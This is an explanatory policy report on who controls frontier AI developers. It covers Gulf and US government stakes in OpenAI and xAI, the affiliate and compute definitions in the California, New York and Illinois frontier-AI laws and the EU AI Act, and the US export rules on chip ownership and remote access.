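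Gulf state companies also finance American laboratories. Humain put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026 as part of a $20 billion round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Humain was to receive SpaceX shares after xAI merged with SpaceX, but Elon Musk has enough votes there to choose every director. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* reports that MGX helped lead OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. MGX invested again in November, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu*, which cites Reuters. MGX cannot elect OpenAI's directors because the OpenAI Foundation elects them.

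Abu Dhabi may gain more influence over OpenAI as a customer and supplier than as a shareholder. Shortly before the November round, OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. Habertürk reports that ADNOC will use OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in its operations, supported by computers in the UAE. G42 is also building a data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Abu Dhabi can therefore be OpenAI's investor, landlord and customer at the same time. If the two disagreed about a release, Abu Dhabi could use any of these roles to put pressure on OpenAI, although it would be risking its own investment.

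### American conditions on Gulf compute

Gulf governments can pay for far more chips than the United States has let them buy. The best chips for training AI come mainly from American companies, and exporting them to the Gulf requires a US licence. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting rules. Licensing gives the US government something like a reserved power over compute commitments without owning shares, although US officials do consider who owns the buyer.

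Microsoft attached conditions when it invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to follow security rules for the technology it would receive, remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud.

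Microsoft could impose such terms because G42 needed its technology and needed American officials to trust the arrangement. A minority shareholder with one director could not normally do this to a company chaired by a senior member of the ruling family. Microsoft can also enforce the agreement by limiting G42's access to its cloud, which takes effect faster than a shareholder dispute.

The US government has less power once the chips have arrived. It can refuse the next licence or punish the buyer, but it cannot easily repossess computers in Abu Dhabi. It has the most influence over a company that expects to need more chips soon, so it keeps more control by issuing licences in batches than by approving a ten-year supply at the start. The licence conditions serve American interests, mainly by keeping the technology away from China, and would not necessarily prevent Humain or G42 from releasing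 a model that was unsafe for some other reason.

### The proposed US stake in OpenAI

In mid-2026 the US government discussed becoming a shareholder in OpenAI. Sam Altman had first suggested the idea to the Trump administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* reported that OpenAI might give the government equity voluntarily, but that the two sides had not settled any terms. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) described a proposal for leading AI companies to each put 5% of their equity into a fund similar to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil revenue. The plan might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether the other companies supported it.

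Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take very large stakes in the main AI companies, while Trump preferred small ones that left the companies under private management, according to The Tech Portal's *Trump administration considers taking stakes in OpenAI and other AI giants* (2026). A large enough voting stake could make the government the parent of an ordinary company, but a 5% holding would not, unless it came with special rights.

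An ordinary 5% shareholder would have little influence over OpenAI because the Foundation has power over the board. The stake would not let the government block a data-centre lease or a model release. The government would also have no funding to withhold, since OpenAI would be donating the equity.

Two earlier American deals show that the rights attached to a stake matter much more than its size. In August 2025, the U.S. government acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% cheaply, but only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%, which gives Intel a reason to keep that business. Two months earlier, the government had obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company.

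| Company | State's holding | Directors | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing ByteDance Technology | 1% | One of three | Backed by the internet regulator |
| Intel | About 10% | None | A warrant that discourages the sale of its factories |
| U.S. Steel | Golden share only | One | Vetoes over moving headquarters, closing certain plants and cutting promised investment |
| OpenAI, as proposed | 5% | Not settled | Not settled |

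A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel could give the US government real control over OpenAI if it included a veto over compute commitments or releases. None of the reports describes such a veto. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* says the shares would probably go into a public investment fund instead of being held directly by officials, which would make them harder to use for day-to-day influence. Congress could still instruct the fund's managers when it set up the fund, or change those instructions later.

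The US government has already influenced model releases without owning shares in the developers. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small number of government-approved partners. Around the same time, the administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from foreign users, then lifted the restriction after Anthropic promised fixes. The OECD would not normally count such influence as ownership control if it came through genuine regulation.

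A stake could make this regulation less strict, because the government would profit when OpenAI's value rose. A 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion and would be worth $62.5 billion at the November valuation of $1.25 trillion. At the November valuation, a safety delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the fund $6.25 billion. For this kind of reason, the OECD recommends that states keep their roles as owner and regulator separate.

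The incentive would probably be weak at first. $62.5 billion divided among about 340 million Americans is roughly $180 each. If the fund paid out 4% of that a year, each person would receive about $7, too little to make many voters object to a delay. The payment would matter more if several AI companies joined and their shares rose sharply, because officials who held back a model would then be reducing a payment voters had come to expect.

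## How regulation counts affiliates

A rule aimed at large AI developers has to specify which companies' revenue, compute and conduct to add together. A group may train its models in one company and sell them through another. A regulator that judged the two separately could miss a very large developer, because neither company both trains models and has customers.

### One definition in three states

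California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person". Control can be direct or "through one or more intermediaries", such as a holding company. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition.

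Under these laws, a frontier model must have been trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", the basic calculations that chips perform. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or started to. It is a large frontier developer if it "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois thresholds "materially identical" to those in the other two states.

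| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 (engrossed bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| "Control" | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| "Person" | Not defined | Includes a "group of persons acting in concert" | Same as New York |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
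| Duties the others lack | None listed here | A list of the developer's main owners | A yearly independent audit |

The engrossed bill is the version that one chamber of the Illinois legislature sent to the other. The governor signed the final act on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). New York's governor signed the current text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

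The RAISE Act doesn't define control, but its wording on affiliates closely follows the SEC's definition, so a court might also borrow the SEC's broad definition of control. New York's Department of Financial Services, which administers the Act, could presumably define the term by regulation.

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as a light-touch law for developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". The law's revenue test can miss some of them. A laboratory that had raised $10 billion from investors and sold nothing could train a frontier model without being a large developer, provided it had no affiliate with substantial sales. The test does not count partners' capital or borrowing, which can also fund a unit. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a large developer to cover "well-resourced"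 developers, and it could propose counting capital as well.

### Compute split between sister companies

The laws add an affiliate's revenue to the developer's, but they have no similar rule for compute. Suppose one subsidiary uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and a sister subsidiary uses another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it through reinforcement learning. Later training counts towards a model's total, so the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model. Under SB 53, however, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that threshold, and neither subsidiary has done so alone.

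That condition sensibly protects a small company that uses a little compute to adapt another company's very large model, but it leaves a gap when sister companies split the compute for one project. New York can probably close the gap by treating the sister companies as a group acting in concert, and so as one person. California would have to persuade a court that the subsidiaries were a single developer, or that the one that planned the project intended to use all the compute.

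### A laboratory without revenue and a company with $2 billion

Suppose Lab has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and had no revenue last year. Sales, which trains nothing, had revenue of $2 billion. Parent owns 80% of each. Lab and Sales are affiliates because Parent controls both, and their combined revenue is four times the limit. Lab is therefore a large frontier developer under SB 53. Sales and Parent are not developers, so the law places no duties on them.

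Now suppose there is no Parent. Sales owns 45% of Lab and has a contract to resell Lab's models, for which it will start paying a royalty next year. Lab is a frontier developer as before, but it is a large one only if Sales controls it:

| Lab's duties under SB 53 | Common control | 45% stake without control |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model by the time it deploys it | Yes | Yes |
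| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Yes | No |
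| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | None under this law |

So without an affiliate's revenue, Lab would not have to publish a framework like the one OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53. It would still have to report a dangerous incident, but California could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to report one.

Whether a 45% stake gives Sales control of Lab depends on who holds the rest. If Lab's founders own the other 55% and vote together, Sales cannot choose the board. If thousands of investors own it and holders of 80% of all the shares vote, Sales casts 56% of the votes and will usually win. A contract might also give Sales control, even without any shares, if it let Sales approve Lab's budget or choose its chief executive. An ordinary resale agreement gives Sales no power over Lab's management.

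The uncertainty may end after a full year of payments, because a 30% royalty on $2 billion is $600 million, which would put Lab over the limit on its own revenue. A smaller royalty raises a different problem, because SB 53 does not specify whether to count payments between affiliates. If Lab and Sales are under common control, and Sales receives $400 million from customers and pays $150 million of it to Lab, their combined gross revenues are $550 million, which is above the limit. Consolidated accounts would leave out the internal payment and show $400 million.

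SB 53 also leaves it unclear when a company in a group deploys a model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to "a third party". If Lab gives its model only to a sister company, Lab could argue that the sister is not a third party. The sister could then sell access to the public without having to publish a transparency report, because it is not a frontier developer. A court would probably look for a way to reject this argument, since it would defeat the law's purpose. It could find that Lab made the model available to the public through its sister. The problem is smaller with a 45% stake, because Sales is then much more clearly a third party.

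The developer, not the parent, is liable for the penalty. If Lab has no income, Parent effectively decides whether Lab can pay. A $1 million penalty would be trivial for a group with $2 billion of revenue, so publicity and the risk of other lawsuits probably do more to make the group comply.

A parent's decisions can change which duties apply. If Parent sold most of Lab and gave up control, Lab might no longer be legally required to publish a safety framework, and Parent could no longer demand one. An agreement made before the sale could require Lab to keep its framework whatever its size.

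### What regulators learn about owners

New York will require each large frontier developer to file a statement about its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who holds an interest of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years. If either is publicly traded, the statement need only name owners of 50% or more.

In the example, a private Lab would have to disclose Sales's 45% stake only if it was already a large developer. The regulator would therefore not have this information when it needs it to decide whether Lab is large, and would have to ask Lab directly or find out some other way.

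The RAISE Act does not define an "interest", so it is unclear which owners some listed companies have to name. Anthropic's founders' company has 50.1% of general stockholder votes and no claim to profits. It has to appear on the list if votes count as an interest, but may not have to if only financial rights count. Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic are below 50% on either reading. OpenAI, as long as it stays private, would have to name the OpenAI Foundation and its other large shareholders.

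The audit rule in Illinois's engrossed bill has a similar gap. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other but does not mention the developer's affiliates. It is unclear whether an auditor that earns most of its income from the developer's parent would qualify.

### Providers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, regardless of revenue. If Sales commissions a model from Lab and releases it as its own, Sales is the provider even though it didn't train the model. If Lab releases the model under its own name and Sales only resells it, Lab is the provider.

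The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so needs stricter safety measures, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American states' threshold. These measures apply in full to a subsidiary without revenue, so the EU has less need to decide which companies are the subsidiary's affiliates.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ (40%) to modify it becomes a provider, but one that uses 6 × 10²⁴ (20%) does not. If two sister companies each used 20%, the Commission would have to decide whether to add their compute together.

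Group size matters more when the Commission sets a fine. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lab has no turnover of its own, so its maximum would be €15 million, rising to €60 million if the Commission also counted a sister company's turnover of €2 billion.

The act's wording supports arguments for basing fines on either the provider's turnover or the whole group's. Its general penalty rules use the word "undertaking", which in EU competition law means the whole economic unit, usually including a parent with decisive influence over the company that broke the rules. In Akzo Nobel (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares is presumed to have such influence. But the rule on fines for general-purpose models refers to the provider's turnover and does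 not mention undertakings. The Commission has good reason to count the group's turnover, since a group could otherwise limit its fines by making a company without revenue the provider.

### The 50% rule for exports

Export officials, by contrast, want to know whether a customer belongs to a company they have already restricted. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods such as advanced chips. The list's restrictions used to cover a listed company's branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries, unless officials listed those too (Federal Register, 2025). A listed company could therefore create a new subsidiary and buy through it until officials listed it.

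The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the list, tried to end this with its Affiliates Rule, in force from 29 September 2025. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least 50%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that officials add the stakes of different listed owners together, so holdings of 30% and 20% are enough. Control alone does not automatically bring a subsidiary under the rule, even when a listed company with 40% of the shares appoints the whole board.

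The rule follows ownership down a chain, so coverage can be out of step with the listed company's share of profits. If a listed company owns 50% of Middle and Middle owns 50% of Bottom, the rule covers Bottom, even though the listed company has a claim to only 25% of Bottom's profits. If the listed company owns 49% of Middle and Middle owns all of Bottom, the rule covers neither, even though the listed company's claim to Bottom's profits is 49%. If a listed state holding company had a majority at every level, the rule would cover each subsidiary down to the one that buys the chips.

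BIS soon suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own export controls on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS has neither withdrawn the rule nor changed its substance, so the rule will take effect again unless BIS acts. Until then, the list's restrictions do not apply to a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company unless it is listed itself, though suppliers must still investigate signs that it is buying for its parent.

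This uncertainty matters for long compute commitments. A foreign subsidiary may sign for several years of chip deliveries while the rule is suspended and then lose access to later batches because of who owns its parent, even if it can pay for them.

### Chips rented by foreign subsidiaries

A company that cannot import advanced chips may be able to rent them abroad. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries then grew to serve Chinese customers. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider shipped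 nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A new rule closed most of this route on 19 November 2026. Under its main test, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides a restricted company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

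A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore restricted, even if it pays for the chips from its own revenue and no company in the group is on the Entity List. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, so a group cannot avoid it just by paying an unrelated company to do the training.

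Lawyers describe the ownership test differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a test that covers customers owned or controlled by people or companies in a restricted country. That could cover a joint venture with no single parent, which a test based on the ultimate parent's headquarters might miss. A data centre's staff must also check whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control its customers. If the staff cannot or will not provide this information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships.

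The compute threshold applies to one data centre, or to several that share computing resources or workloads. A group that rents 7 million units at each of two unconnected sites would use 14 million in total without exceeding the limit at either site. If two of its subsidiaries each rented 7 million at the same site, the supplier could hardly ignore the total, because all 14 million would be for the same parent.

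The rule also affects chips already in data centres. An operator that begins to serve a restricted company above the threshold needs authorisation. Operators that already do so have 90 days from the effective date, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator may therefore have to stop supplying a subsidiary in the middle of a lease, and the contract determines who bears the cost.

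BIS may face a court challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests officials doubted they already had it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, except in deals that involve only approved companies, so the Gulf's state-owned buyers still need American consent.

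### Cases that turned on a hidden link

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over its Chinese subsidiary's sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The university had bought under another name. The case shows that a parent can face heavy penalties for what employees of a foreign subsidiary knew about a customer. It did not test an ownership threshold, because the buyer was the listed university itself.

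The state AI laws have had less time to produce such cases. New York's and Illinois's don't take effect until January 2027. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on other laws, so a court could decide it without interpreting "affiliate" in SB 53.

### Ownership percentages or actual control

A 50% ownership test would misclassify several of the most important parents in AI:

| Owner and company | Owner's financial stake | Meets a 50% ownership test | Controls the company |
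|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | 26% in October 2025 | No | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic | None | No | Yes, through the board |
| OpenAI and the Deployment Company | Majority | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic and Ode | 20% if stakes match contributions | No | Probably not |
| Blue Owl's funds and Meta's Hyperion campus | 80% | Yes | Disputed, because Meta builds and manages the site |

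A control test better reflects who makes the decisions, and it is harder to evade, since a company that cuts its stake from 50% to 49% normally keeps most of its influence. The drawback is that control may depend on private contracts, voting agreements and shareholder turnout. The developer has to judge its own status first and has a reason to choose the reading that gives it fewer duties.

An ownership test is easier to apply. BIS chose 50% partly because exporters already used that figure for Treasury sanctions. Exporters can be liable even for honest mistakes, which is a strong argument for a test they can apply before shipping. But the test works only if exporters can identify a company's owners, and many companies do not publish this information. BIS therefore treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that requires further checks. It also asked for comments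 on whether the threshold should be lower than 50%.

The better test depends on who has to apply it. Thousands of exporters need a quick answer about foreign customers whose contracts they will never see, so a percentage threshold, with warning signs to check for stakes below it, is reasonable. State AI laws apply to a small number of developers, which know their own shareholders and contracts, so regulators can examine control case by case. Regulators could make the test more predictable by presuming control above a certain stake, perhaps one-third of the votes, and letting the developer prove otherwise. In the two-company example, Lab would have to show that Sales's 45% stake did not give Sales control.

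When California's officials review SB 53's definitions, they must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both criteria favour a numerical threshold over an undefined term, but a purely financial percentage would exclude the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust from the definition of a parent.
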